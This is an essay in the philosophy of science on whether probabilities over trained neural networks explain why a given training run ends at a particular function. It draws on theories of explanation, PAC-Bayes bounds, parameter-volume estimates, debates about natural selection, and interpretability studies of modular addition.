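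Railton thinks an explanation of a chance event must derive the event's probability from theory, as well as get the number right. His main example is a uranium-238 nucleus, which has almost no chance of decaying in any given second, yet sometimes does. His explanation derives from quantum theory a law that gives every such nucleus a certain probability of decaying in a given time, applies the law to this nucleus, and adds that the nucleus did, by chance, decay. It doesn't show that the decay had to happen. A similar explanation of a training run would derive P_SGD(f|S) from the architecture, the data and the optimiser, then add that this run ended at f. The Gaussian-process calculation is the closest thing to such a derivation so far, but it gives P_B, which only approximates P_SGD.

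On Railton's view, a factor can help to explain an outcome that it made less likely. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton 1981), a weedkiller cuts a plant's chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 99.99% to 5%, and the plant survives. Railton includes the spraying in the explanation of the plant's survival. By the same reasoning, the perceptron rule helps to explain a run that ended at "x₁ and x₂", although it cut the probability of that function from 10% to about 4%. But that probability describes the training process, and in the only run that ends at this function, the rule never changes a parameter.

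Woodward denies that probabilities explain individual outcomes. In his view, an explanation identifies something that would have changed the outcome had it been different. Quantum theory explains a particle's chance of passing through a barrier by showing how that chance depends on the barrier and the particle's energy. But a different chance would not have determined whether a given particle got through. Similarly, adding max-pooling to a network in the 2021 experiments raised the probability of its most accurate function. The architecture therefore helps to explain that probability, but it doesn't follow that any particular run would have produced a different function without max-pooling.

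Woodward allows a cause to explain a single event even if the event was improbable given that cause. In a standard example, only untreated syphilis causes a form of paralysis called paresis, and about a quarter of untreated patients develop it. Jones's syphilis explains his paresis, because he would not have developed it without syphilis. Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why he didn't develop paresis, even though that was the more probable outcome.

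A training example can give the same kind of explanation as the syphilis. In the run that starts at w₁ = w₂ = 0, b = −1, the perceptron computes "always 0" at first and "x₁ or x₂" at the end. If the correct output on (1,1) had been 0 instead of 1, the parameters would never have moved, so that example explains why the run left "always 0". The explanation would hold even if only one run in a million ended at "x₁ or x₂".

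### The seed as a hidden cause

Railton limits his account to processes that are really random, such as radioactive decay. A training run isn't one of them, because the seed settles all its random choices in advance. The randomness in P_SGD(f|S) comes only from the choice of seed, and if the engineer simply types 0, even that choice may not be random.

Hempel's theory has the same difficulty. Suppose that 99% of people with glandular fever get swollen lymph glands, but only 10% do if they have had the disease before without swelling. If Jones is in the second group, the 99% figure doesn't explain his swelling. Under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, we must use the narrowest class that our knowledge allows if the probability in it differs from the probability in the wider class. For a training run, that class consists of runs with the same initial parameters and the same order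 of data, and every function has a probability of 1 or 0 within it. The 4% for "x₁ and x₂" becomes 100% once we know that the run started at w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = −1.

Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, adds that the generalisation must be lawlike. "Runs with seed 17 end at f" is a poor candidate because the seed is only a label, and another software library would turn 17 into different initial parameters. Those parameters affect where the run ends, and a full explanation would follow them through every update.

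The seed also limits which outcomes are possible. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, so a fixed program can produce at most that many different runs. If a function has a probability of 10^−30 under ideal random draws, then almost certainly no seed leads to it and no number of reruns would produce it.

Railton later found a use for probabilities in deterministic cases. In classical physics, a gas has one definite initial state and follows exact laws, so its behaviour isn't random. But statistical arguments show that almost every initial state leads to equilibrium. We can therefore learn from them that the outcome hardly depends on the details of the initial state, even though they don't trace the path of the particular gas.

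P_SGD gives the same kind of information about a training run. If 99% of seeds lead to one function, the choice of seed hardly matters, and an explanation can leave it out and cite the architecture, the data and the optimiser. If 4% of seeds lead to a function, the starting point or the order of the data made a difference, but we can't tell from the probability which feature of the starting point or order was responsible. High probability therefore matters after all, though not for Hempel's reason. It shows that another seed would probably have given the same outcome, which answers the kind of what-if question Woodward wants explanations to address.

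### How finely to describe the outcome

In *Probable Explanation* (1976), Mellor defends the view that an explanation must make its outcome probable. One of his examples is a fair coin landing tails at least once in ten tosses. The chance of this is 1,023 in 1,024. But any exact sequence of ten tosses has a chance of only 1 in 1,024, so the same tosses are either very probable or very improbable depending on how we describe them.

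Mingard and colleagues measured how often each of their 100 MNIST test images received the wrong label. To predict the probability of a complete labelling, they multiplied the error frequencies of the images it got wrong by the correct-label frequencies of the rest. The predictions closely matched the observed probabilities for both SGD and the Gaussian process, so errors on different images were nearly independent across runs, at least for the common functions that the experiment could count.

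For a simple calculation, suppose that each image has a 1% chance of error, independent of the others. The probability of labelling all of them correctly is then

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \quad\text{for 100 images}, \qquad 0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44} \quad\text{for 10,000 images.}$$

The perfect labelling is still the most probable single labelling of the 10,000 images, so any other labelling is even less likely. Yet the number of errors is predictable. Its average is 100 and its standard deviation is about 10, so only about one run in a million would have an error rate outside the range 0.5% to 1.5%.

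On Hempel's view, we could therefore explain why the network's error rate is about 1% but never why it gave exactly these 10,000 answers. Woodward objects that this makes explanation too easy, because some range around any result will have a high probability. For example, the error rate is certain to be between 0% and 100%. The objection is weaker if the question determines how the result is described before anyone sees it. Someone who asks why such networks generalise is asking about the error rate, while someone who asks why this network mistook a 4 for a 9 is asking about one image.

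In the MNIST experiment, the chance of error varied by many orders of magnitude from image to image, and a few hard images caused most of the errors. Suppose that one image in 100 has a 95% chance of error and each of the others about 0.05%. The average error is still 1%, but the probability of a perfect labelling is about 5%, compared with 37% if every image had a 1% chance of error. The most probable labelling, at about 90%, gets only the hard image wrong. In the experiment, too, the most probable function made one mistake. A run's error on the hard image depends little on its seed, whereas an error on one of the other images would require an unusual seed. So the same probability distribution can explain a lot about one mistake in a run and very little about another.

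Being nearly certain of a run's overall error rate depends on errors being independent across images. If instead 1% of runs got every image wrong and the rest got every image right, the average error would still be 1%, but no single run would have that error rate. Real runs can fail as a whole in a similar way, as the two unstable language models did in the study by van der Wal and colleagues. The study's other runs scored alike but often disagreed on particular questions, which fits independence better.

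The most detailed description of a run's outcome is its list of final parameters. Woodward points out that any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, although some value must occur. Computers store parameters to limited precision, so the probability of an exact list isn't zero, but it is far too small to explain the outcome by Hempel's standard.

### A guarantee for the average run

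Overall error is much more predictable than a particular function, so the sampling account explains it more naturally. Valle Pérez and colleagues linked error to the prior with a PAC-Bayes bound, named after the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) branch of learning theory. The bound limits the average error of functions drawn from a distribution, based on how much probability the prior gave to functions that fit the data.

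Let U be the set of functions that fit m training examples. P(U) is their total prior probability, the same quantity as P(S) in the formula for the posterior. Write ε(f) for the probability that f mislabels a new example. The average error of a distribution Q over functions is then

$$\epsilon(Q) = \sum_f Q(f)\,\epsilon(f)$$

A theorem by John Langford and Matthias Seeger applies to any prior P chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every distribution Q satisfies

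$$\hat\epsilon \ln\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\epsilon} + (1-\hat\epsilon)\ln\frac{1-\hat\epsilon}{1-\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}$$

where ε is the average error on new examples, ε̂ is the average error on the training examples and KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions drawn from Q, a measure of how far Q has moved from the prior.

In the realisable case, where some function fits the data perfectly, two simplifications follow if Q is the posterior. Every function in the posterior has zero training error, so ε̂ = 0 and the left side becomes −ln(1 − ε). The posterior also multiplies the prior probability of each function in U by the same factor, 1/P(U), so the KL term is ln(1/P(U)). The result is

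$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

A short argument shows where this comes from. A function with error ε(f) fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε(f))^m. Give each function that fits the weight P(f)/(1 − ε(f))^m, and give the others zero. Averaged over training sets, each function's weight is at most P(f), so the average of the total is at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the total is no more than 1/δ, dividing by P(U) gives

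$$\sum_{f \in U} \frac{P(f)}{P(U)}\,\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon(f))^m} \le \frac{1}{\delta\,P(U)}$$

The left side is the posterior average of 1/(1 − ε(f))^m. This expression curves upwards as ε(f) grows, so its average is at least its value at the average error. Taking logarithms and dividing by m gives a slightly tighter version of the bound, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2m/δ) and m in place of m − 1.

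For example, suppose m = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and P(U) = e^−1000, or about 10^−434. Then ln(1/P(U)) is 1,000, ln(2m/δ) is about 14.5, and the right side is 1,014.5/9,999, or about 0.1015. So ε is at most 1 − e^−0.1015, about 9.6%. Even a prior probability this small therefore gives a useful guarantee. If every labelling of the 10,000 examples had the same prior probability, P(U) would be 2^−10,000, or about e^−6931, and the limit would be 50.1%, no better than guessing. The limit depends mainly on the average factor by which each additional example reduces P(U).

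Valle Pérez and his co-authors estimated P(U) with a Gaussian process and compared the bound with the errors of trained networks. Each network learned from 10,000 images to tell the first five classes of a data set from the other five. The figures are percentages.

| Data | Network | Average error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 |
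| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The bounds are about 1.5 to 6 times the real errors, but they rank the three data sets correctly. Replacing more of the training labels with random ones lowered P(U) by many orders of magnitude and raised both the bound and the real error. In Woodward's terms, the bound shows how the average error would change if the data were different.

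Valle Pérez and his co-authors interpret ε as the average error over runs. An average of 9.6% is compatible with 19% of runs guessing at random and the rest making no mistakes. Markov's inequality rules out anything much worse, since if 20% of runs had an error of 50% or more, the average would be at least 10%. The bound therefore limits how many runs can go badly wrong but doesn't show whether a particular run is one of them. The confidence level δ is separate and refers to the chance that the training set is misleading.

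The bound is also about the posterior, so it covers SGD only on the informal assumption that SGD samples functions in nearly the same proportions. The general theorem shows what a departure would cost. For any distribution Q over functions that fit the data,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_B)$$

If SGD makes no function more than 1,000 times as probable as the posterior does, the last term is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. In the example, the limit rises only from 9.6% to 9.7%. But here the functions must cover all possible inputs, and the 2021 experiments found agreement within a factor of ten for labellings of 100 images. Small differences in the chance of error on each image multiply as the number of images grows, so the factor for complete functions, which nobody has measured, could be vastly larger.

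### The volume around one trained network

The PAC-Bayes bound pools all the functions that fit the data. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose instead started from a single trained network. They estimated what they call its local volume, the probability that randomly drawn parameters would land close enough to the network's own to behave almost identically.

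Two networks counted as behaving similarly if the KL divergence between their predictions, averaged over a set of inputs, was below 0.01 nats. The region around the trained network consists of every point in parameter space that a straight line from the network's parameters can reach without crossing this limit.

To estimate the size of the region, they picked a random direction and searched for the distance r at which the change in the network's behaviour reached the limit. In n dimensions, the volume depends on the average of rⁿ over all directions. They also weighted each point by its probability under the distribution used to initialise the network, because some parameters don't affect the outputs, so the unweighted volume could be infinite.

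The average is hard to estimate because r is raised to the power of the number of parameters. For a network with 31 million parameters, a direction in which r is 1% longer counts about 10^134,000 times as much. Rare long directions therefore dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose sampled more often from directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They identified these directions from statistics that the Adam optimiser already keeps during training. This raised the estimates considerably. The chance of overestimating a volume by more than 100 orders of magnitude is below 10^−100, so the results are reliable lower limits, but nobody knows how far the true volumes lie above them.

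For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was

$$\Pr(\text{Pythia 31M}) \approx \frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^{8}}}$$

which is 1 divided by a number with 360 million zeros. This looks like an extraordinary coincidence, but spread over 31 million parameters it comes to roughly twelve factors of ten for each. The figure also depends on the limit. The estimated volume grew as the limit raised to the power n/2, so allowing 100 times as much divergence would multiply the probability by about 10^31,000,000. And "almost identical behaviour" here means similar predictions on 20 passages of text, about 11,000 tokens in total.

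The negative logarithm of the probability measures how much information it takes to specify the network's behaviour, given the initial distribution. For Pythia 31M, this is estimated at about 1.2 billion bits. Storing its 31 million parameters as 32-bit numbers takes only about a billion bits, so the estimate is a very loose measure of the network's complexity. Such estimates are more useful for comparing networks or following one network through training.

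The estimated volume of Pythia 31M dropped quickly early in training and then shrank steadily, as expected of a network taking in information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They trained one of them, the "poisoned" network, to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the ordinary training data. At the end of training, the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. The volumes differed even when measured on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. But for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller one only after about 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images also diverged from the other network's. A network that has learned little also has a large volume, so volume can indicate good generalisation only among networks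 that fit the training data equally well.

This evidence agrees with the volume hypothesis, but a local volume isn't the probability that training would produce the network. It ignores the training data, and it leaves out distant regions of parameter space with the same behaviour, such as the copies one gets by swapping hidden units along with their weights. It also leaves out the optimiser. Scherlis and Belrose make this last omission explicit by comparing two regions A and B, both with low training loss:

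$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{d(A)}{d(B)}$$

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and μ₀ is the probability that the initial parameters fall there. The density d = P/μ₀ measures how strongly training concentrates runs in that region. If training sampled the posterior exactly, two regions with the same training loss would have the same density, so the density term would be zero. A weaker version of the hypothesis requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term.

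The experiments estimated volumes but not densities, so they can show that a poisoned network occupies less volume than a normal one, but not how much more often ordinary training would reach the normal one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the region of starting points that lead to a given final behaviour. The probability of that region would almost exactly equal the share of runs that end in that behaviour, but they have not yet estimated it.

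## Filtering networks and changing one network

Conditioning on the training data turns the prior into the posterior by ruling out every function that fails to fit. Natural selection similarly removes some individuals, and philosophers of biology have long disagreed about whether this can explain anything about those that remain.

### Sober and Neander on natural selection

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection explains which traits a population contains but not why any individual has its traits. Witteveen's *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2019) illustrates this with Rose, who only has blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes rather than brown. It doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes, because he would have them whatever she preferred.

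Rose chooses among people who already exist, whereas natural selection also affects who is born. Sober also has an argument for this case, which *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) sets out premise by premise. In a small family tree where each organism has one parent, selection favours trait G over trait B. Organism 3, which has G, leaves two offspring, and organism 2 leaves none. If selection had favoured B instead, organism 3 would either have had no offspring or have passed on G as before. Either way, its offspring organism 4 would not have had B, so selection doesn't explain why organism 4 has G rather than B. The argument assumes that organism 4 could not have had a different parent, a view called origin essentialism.

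Karen Neander replied that natural selection is cumulative. Each round of selection changes the material for the next round of variation, so selection helps to create complex traits as well as sorting them. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates the difference this makes with an example from Richard Dawkins. A lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and only one sequence of letters is correct. Someone who spins every wheel once a second would need about 10^25 years on average to find it. Someone who stops turning each wheel once it shows the right letter would need about ten minutes if the wheels must be solved in order, and under two minutes if not.

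### The argument applied to training

A similar argument can be made about neural networks. The version below is an adaptation, and neither Sober nor his critics proposed it.

1. Conditioning on the training data only discards candidate networks that don't fit the data.
2. Discarding other candidates doesn't make a surviving network what it is.
3. On the sampling account, training amounts to conditioning on the training data.
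4. So the sampling account doesn't explain why a particular trained network computes its function.

This argument depends more on the image of a filter than Sober's does. According to Helgeson's *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection and Individuals* (2015), Neander took Sober to be describing selection as a kind of sieve, but Sober's reasoning doesn't require that picture.

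### Guess-and-check as a filter

The first premise follows from the definition of the posterior. In the 27-setting example, the check on input (1,1) removes 17 settings, and each of the other ten computes the same function as before. Some versions of the posterior give poorly fitting candidates less weight instead of discarding them. This doesn't change the candidates either, so the premise needs only a small amendment.

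Guess-and-check is the clearest case for the second premise because it literally filters networks. Suppose it draws the parameters w₁ = w₂ = 0, b = 1, which compute "always 1", and keeps them because they output 1 on (1,1). If the correct output had been 0, guess-and-check would have rejected them and drawn others, but they would still have computed "always 1". The training example explains why the engineer ended up with a network that gets (1,1) right, much as Rose's preference explains why her partners have blue eyes.

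Neander's reply doesn't help here, because guess-and-check isn't cumulative. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, like spinning all 23 wheels at once. Arthur's definition of cumulative selection requires a system whose features vary at random, whose states differ in how long they last, and whose current state lasts about as long as its recent ones. Random search fails the last condition because it keeps nothing from one guess to the next. A stack of increasingly fine sieves fails the first condition because it sorts a fixed collection of beads without producing new ones.

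Engineers also filter networks that gradient descent has trained. A team might train ten networks from different seeds and release the one with the best score. This choice explains why the team released a high-scoring network, but the nine rejected runs had no effect on the released network's parameters.

### Birch and Witteveen on explaining individual traits

Birch thinks Sober's test of relevance is too strict. On that test, selection for G over B helps explain why an organism has G rather than B only if the same organism would have had B under the opposite selection. Birch gives the example of a traveller stuck in London because of leaves on the line there and a drivers' strike in Paris. Removing either obstacle alone wouldn't have got the traveller to Paris, so the test implies that neither explains the failure to get there, although both plainly do.

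Birch prefers the philosopher Michael Strevens's criterion for explaining why one thing happened rather than another. The events that explain this are the actual events that would have to change in the most plausible story where the other thing happened. Strevens calls them "switching events".

Birch applies this to an organism with genotype AB whose ancestor three generations earlier was also AB. To explain why it isn't ab, we need a story in which two mutations occur in its line of descent. Organisms with those mutations would have died out under the actual selection pressures, so the story must change the pressures too. Selection therefore counts as a switching event. Birch expects the same whenever an alternative trait could arise only through unfit intermediate forms, for example, when explaining why an insect resembles a stick rather than a leaf.

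Witteveen objects that asking why this organism is AB rather than ab presupposes that the organism exists. Selection affects only whether it exists, and given that it does, mutation and inheritance account for its genotype. Birch's story changes the selection pressures only to ensure that the organism is born. Witteveen also revises Sober's test to exclude backup causes, such as the strike when the leaves already block the line, and finds that selection still fails it.

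The two views also differ about guess-and-check. Suppose someone asks why the network that guess-and-check kept computes "always 1" rather than "always 0". In the most plausible scenario where the kept network computes "always 0", both the random draw and the training example are different, because the actual example rules out "always 0". By Birch's reasoning, the training example therefore helps explain the network's function. Witteveen's objection is stronger here than in biology, because the parameters have their values before the check, just as Thom had blue eyes before he met Rose. The second premise seems true of guess-and-check if the question is about those particular parameters.

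### Gradient descent and development

The third premise is the weakest. Gradient descent starts with one network and changes it repeatedly. The perceptron rule in the 27-setting example partly filters networks and partly changes them. Ten of its 27 runs start with the right answer on (1,1), and the rule leaves those networks as they are, as a filter would. It changes the function in the other 17 runs, of which ten end at "always 1", three at "x₁ or x₂", two at "x₁" and two at "x₂". A real network has almost no chance of fitting thousands of examples before training, so training changes the function in practically every real run.

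Witteveen's and Sober's versions of the negative view both allow inheritance and development to explain an individual's traits, and gradient descent resembles development more than selection. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), who study how the field's algorithms have evolved, call the process that turns an algorithm's text into a trained model "development". In this comparison, selection happens when researchers keep some algorithms and abandon others. Someone who agrees with Sober about natural selection can therefore accept that the data and the optimiser explain why a trained network computes one function rather than another.

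Filtering can also change how an individual develops. In a case Witteveen discusses, an individual develops a trait only if a large enough proportion of the rest of the population has a certain trait, and selection maintains that proportion. He counts this as a developmental explanation with a selective component. Removing offensive pages from a language model's training data is similar. It filters documents rather than networks, but each network trained on the remaining pages develops differently as a result.

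Arthur, by contrast, classifies gradient descent on a single network as cumulative selection, because the updates vary the parameters, a network far from a good solution has steep gradients and soon changes, and a small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last. He admits that the gradient directs the variation, and compares this to selective breeding. A problem with this account is that gradients can also be small where the loss is high, so a network can persist in a state that performs badly.

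*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) presents training as strengthening useful patterns of weights and weakening others without producing new variation, which is closer to filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong post *optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is selection, since it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another commenter replies that each update can count as a choice among all possible small steps, with the slope of the loss as the criterion.

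The filter argument depends on what the process acts on, not on whether we call it "selection". If training sorts patterns of weights inside a network, Sober's point might apply to the patterns, because sorting wouldn't explain why a given pattern has its form. If training instead chooses among possible steps, each choice determines where the next step starts, which is the cumulative effect that Neander emphasised. Either way, training changes the network whose function we want to explain.

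### Equal distributions, different processes

Defenders of the sampling account can reply that they never claimed training works by filtering. The experiments compared two distributions of outcomes, P_SGD and P_B, and different processes can produce the same distribution.

The 27-setting example shows this exactly. The network starts at any of the ten settings that output 1 on (1,1). Each step picks one of the three parameters at random, replaces its value with −1, 0 or 1, also at random, and undoes the change if the network no longer outputs 1 on (1,1). A step between two passing settings that differ in one parameter has probability 1/9 in either direction, and such steps connect all ten settings. After many steps, the network is therefore equally likely to be at each of them, so each function has the same probability as in guess-and-check.

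But the training example plays a different part in this process, because it can change which function a network goes on to compute. Suppose the network has w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b = 1, and the next proposed change sets b to −1. The network would then compute "always 0", so the procedure undoes the change. Without the training example, the procedure would have kept it. In guess-and-check, no candidate turns into another, so the example can't have this effect.

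So even a perfect match between P_SGD and P_B would not show that gradient descent is a filter. The "arrival of the frequent" argument, in which a run stops at the first acceptable function it reaches, is about the training process, so it needs separate evidence.

Even a match on every possible training set would not fully settle what would have happened in a particular run. Suppose that 40% of runs end at a function f, and that changing one training label lowers this to 30%. These percentages don't determine how many of the runs that originally ended at f would have ended elsewhere with the same seed and the changed label. If every seed that leads to f after the change also led to f before it, the change made the difference for a quarter of those runs. If no seed leads to f in both cases, it made the difference for all of them.

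The range is narrower when the change in the distribution is larger. If the share of runs ending at f fell from 99% to 1%, the change in the data must have made the difference for at least 98 of every 99 runs that had ended there. Similarly, in an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and their co-authors, training on random labels lowered test accuracy from 85.75% to 9.78%. About 76% or more of the test images must have gone from a right answer to a wrong one, so the change in labels reversed at least about 89% of the original network's right answers.

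The conclusion of the filter argument is therefore too strong, even if its premises are true. When the sampling account correctly predicts a large change of this kind, it helps explain most of the individual outcomes, but explaining how any run arrived at its result requires evidence from that run's history.

### Which network is "this network"?

Asking whether this network could have computed a different function requires a rule for what counts as the same network. Helgeson argues that both sides of the biological dispute need such a rule for organisms. In everyday cases, continuity over time provides one. If Helgeson had walked to work instead of taking the subway, he would have arrived about half an hour later. The imagined walker is Helgeson because both histories lead back to the same man that morning. With natural selection, the actual and imagined histories usually separate generations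 before the organism exists, so continuity can't show which organism in the imagined population, if any, is the same one.

Training changes a network that already exists, so two runs with the same initial parameters but different labels start from the same network. If the architecture changes, for example by adding a layer, the parameters differ from the start and the two runs have no network in common. Explaining an individual network's function by its data therefore raises fewer problems of identity than explaining it by its architecture.

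People may also identify a network by its final parameters, for instance when they mean the file of weights that a company has released. A network with other final parameters is then a different network. The architecture and the final parameters together fix the function, so no change to the training data could have made this network compute anything else. On this reading, training explains why the network exists but not why it computes its function, whatever the training method. The filter argument succeeds too easily here, because by the same reasoning school couldn't explain why an adult can read if the illiterate adult they would have been without school counted as a different person.

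We can also identify a network by its seed, as whatever the run with that seed produces. The data then explain the network's function even in guess-and-check, because the seed fixes the sequence of random draws and the data determine which draw the run stops at. If the run with seed 17 stops at "always 1", it would have stopped at a different function had the correct output on (1,1) been 0.

The table shows whether the training data can help to explain why "this network" computes one function rather than another.

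| Meaning of "this network" | Guess-and-check | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| whatever the run with this seed produces | yes | yes |
| one set of parameters, followed through its updates | no | yes |
| exactly these final parameters | no | no |

The difference between filtering networks and changing one network matters only in the middle row. The right meaning depends on the question. An engineer who asks why a released model makes a certain mistake, and whether different data would have prevented it, is asking about the training run or the network that developed during it. Someone who asks how the released weights produce the mistake is asking about the final parameters.

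## One function, several mechanisms

The sampling account can't explain how a model's weights produce a particular mistake. That depends on the model's mechanism, and the parameter-function map can send networks with different mechanisms to the same function, so neither the prior nor the posterior over functions distinguishes them.

In the 27-setting example, four settings compute "always 1". All four have b = 1 and differ only in whether each weight is 0 or 1. Setting b to 0 in the finished unit, which earlier separated two of them, makes all four compute different functions. The last column of the table covers the 14 runs of the perceptron rule that end at "always 1". Five of those runs have a 2 among their final values.

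| Final weights | Function | Function after setting b to 0 | Share of the four settings | Share of the 14 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both zero | always 1 | always 0 | 1/4 | 3/14 |
| only w₁ positive | always 1 | x₁ | 1/4 | 4/14 |
| only w₂ positive | always 1 | x₂ | 1/4 | 4/14 |
| both positive | always 1 | x₁ or x₂ | 1/4 | 3/14 |

The posterior probability of "always 1" is the sum over the four rows. No test input can distinguish the rows, because the unit has only four possible inputs and outputs 1 on all of them. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, a deliberate change inside the network, and some interventions fail. For example, setting the weights to 0 and leaving b unchanged keeps the output at 1 in every row.

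### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. With a modulus of 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so any two networks that get every pair right compute the same function.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and their attention layers can multiply signals from different inputs together. They also learn an embedding for each input, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. In many of the trained networks, the 59 embeddings lay on circles, with the number a at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59 that sets the spacing.

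Earlier researchers had found that such networks add the two angles, which is how a clock works. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It finds the point at the angle w(a+b) from identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This requires multiplying a signal from a by a signal from b, which attention makes possible. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

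The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points. On a clock face, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15° gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. A network can double an angle t without multiplying signals, because cos(2t) is approximately |cos t| − |sin t|, and ReLU units can compute absolute values.

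The midpoint causes a problem when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza score therefore contains an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite positions:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but many pairs come close. The networks had several circles with different spacings, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. When the researchers left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got all of them right.

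Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms with two measurements. The first compares the output's response to small changes in the embedding of a with its response to small changes in the embedding of b. The two responses should match in the Pizza because it adds the embeddings. In the networks they examined most closely, the similarity was 99.37% for the Pizza and 33.36% for the Clock. The second measurement runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's score depends strongly on a − b. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.

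The Pizza network had constant attention, which can't multiply the two signals, and the Clock network had ordinary attention. The team trained networks with mixtures of the two. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly became Pizzas, and those with a lot mostly became Clocks. The boundary was sharp and moved towards more ordinary attention as the networks got wider. Some networks near it may have used both algorithms, on different circles.

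Most of this variation came from changing the architecture, so it is weaker evidence about what the seed alone can change. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of how these networks work to later research.

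### Two algorithms or one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention are all versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number by combining its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

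The exact theorem does not help with a modulus of 59, because 59 is prime, but networks can do something similar. In the first layer of every architecture the team tested, most units followed the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both with the same frequency. Each of these units is active only for a band of possible answers, which are neighbours when the numbers are reordered according to the unit's frequency. Units with other frequencies are active for different bands, and the correct answer is the one that lies in all the bands.

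They also proved a formula for how many frequencies this takes. For a modulus of 59, five random frequencies are enough to give a 90% probability that the correct answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by at least a tenth of the highest possible score. For a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough. Earlier researchers had found between three and seven frequencies in trained networks of this kind. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups, consistent with the theorem.

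McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links. Two programs can implement it with different data structures and very different machine code. On this view, Clocks and Pizzas are different implementations of the same algorithm.

In a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues deny that there are two kinds of code. They examined the shape that the signals from whole groups of units with the same frequency trace out over all pairs of inputs. In networks with constant attention, the shape was a filled disc, as expected for the Pizza. Networks with ordinary attention also produced a disc, including a Clock network that Zhong's team had published. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

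Zhong and colleagues' measurements still differ between the two networks, so the networks are not identical inside. The disagreement is about which differences count as a difference in mechanism. Describing the networks by their first-layer geometry gives one mechanism, while describing them by how the scores depend on a − b gives two. Even the first-layer geometry can vary. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, traced out a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a flattened torus, so they count both as the same class.

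### Networks that agree only on familiar data

Networks that solve modular addition agree on every possible input. Most tasks have too many inputs to check, so networks with different mechanisms may agree on the test set and disagree elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) designed a task to produce this situation and trained 270 transformers on it.

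Each network read a string of up to 40 parentheses and answered true or false. In the training data, the true strings were all properly nested, and the false ones all had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. Strings for which the two rules give different answers, such as "())(", never appeared in training.

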